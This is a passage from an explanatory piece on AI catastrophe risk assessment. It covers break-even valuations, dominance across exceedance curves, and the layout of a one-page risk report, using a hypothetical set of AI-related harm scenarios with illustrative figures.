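| D. Slow harm from faulty decision systems | $4.5trn |
| B. AI-enabled malware | $9.4trn |
| C. AI-assisted pathogen release | $109trn |

A user who thinks losing control of critical infrastructure is as bad as losing between $5 trillion and $9 trillion can rank all five events without choosing an exact figure. The highest price for any harm in the Swiss severity classes, CHF 87 billion, is about 1% of the break-even price for B, so a modeller who used it would rank E last.

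The price of a life hardly affects this result. B's break-even is $9.0 trillion if deaths are valued at zero and $9.6 trillion if each is valued at $14.2 million. The value of control level 1 matters much more, because B and D both reach that level and are more common than E. Valuing level 1 at $100 billion raises B's break-even to $11.4 trillion and more than doubles D's, to $9.5 trillion.

Break-even prices are most useful for a specific decision. Suppose a safety measure would prevent E entirely and cost $3 billion a year. It would save $1.01 billion a year in economic losses and deaths, so it is worthwhile if avoiding level 4 is worth at least $2 trillion. Officials may find it easier to say whether the true value is above or below $2 trillion than to give an exact figure. The result still depends on E's frequency. If E were ten times as common, the measure would save $10.1 billion a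 year in economic losses and deaths, so it would be worthwhile even if control had no value.

### When one option is better on every curve

Options can sometimes be ranked without converting losses to a common unit. One option dominates another if its exceedance curves are no higher at any threshold for any kind of loss, and lower at one or more thresholds. Suppose two safety rules cost the same, but one halves the frequency of B and the other halves the frequency of both B and E. The second rule is better however much anyone values dollars, deaths or control. This method also works for control levels, because it only requires ranking them.

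In most real choices, no option dominates. For example, a rule that halves B and a rule that prevents E each do better on some part of the curves. Cost also has to count as a kind of loss, and safer options often cost more. The curves are also estimates, so if one option's curve is slightly lower only because of a guess about E's frequency, its apparent dominance may be an error.

Dominance on separate curves can also give the wrong answer for someone who cares about losses happening together. Suppose one policy leaves a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that costs $500 billion and kills 10,000 people. Another leaves a 1.1% chance of a disaster that costs $500 billion but kills no one, and an independent 1.1% chance of one that kills 10,000 people but causes no financial loss. The first policy dominates on both curves, but a government that could survive either loss but not both might reasonably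 choose the second.

### A one-page report

A report on the running example could start with this table.

| Result | Chance in ten years | Average per year | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $500bn | 21% | $23.5bn, without F | B |
| At least 10,000 deaths | 41% | 10,541 deaths, or 830,541 with F | D |
| Control level 4 or higher | 1.1% | None, because levels can't be averaged | E |
| At least one of these | 52% | None | D |
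| At least $500bn and 10,000 deaths in one event | 2.1% | None | C |
| Human extinction | 0.1%, assumed | See deaths | F |

Below the table, the page should have:

- separate curves for dollars and deaths, and a step chart for control levels
- a range for each curve, with the source of the frequencies
- one break-even price for the decision the reader faces
- the rules for grouping losses into events and for deciding when control is lost
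- the harms and events left out
- a version number and date

Kaplan and Garrick would add a row for "other" events, those nobody has thought of, with its own estimated probability. That probability would be a judgement, but a blank row would suggest that the list was complete. They also thought that fully communicating risk takes a family of curves, not just one, which is the reason for showing ranges.

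A bad report often begins with a single index and doesn't give the losses behind it. Other warning signs are weights given without the ranges they apply to, and a "once in 100 years" catastrophe defined without specifying whether losses must pass one threshold or all of them.

A result for only one threshold is another warning sign. If the deaths threshold in the example rose from 10,000 to 11,000, D would no longer pass any of the three thresholds, and the rate of events that pass at least one would fall from once in 14 years to once in 43. The report should show results on both sides of any threshold that somebody could have chosen to make the risk look smaller.
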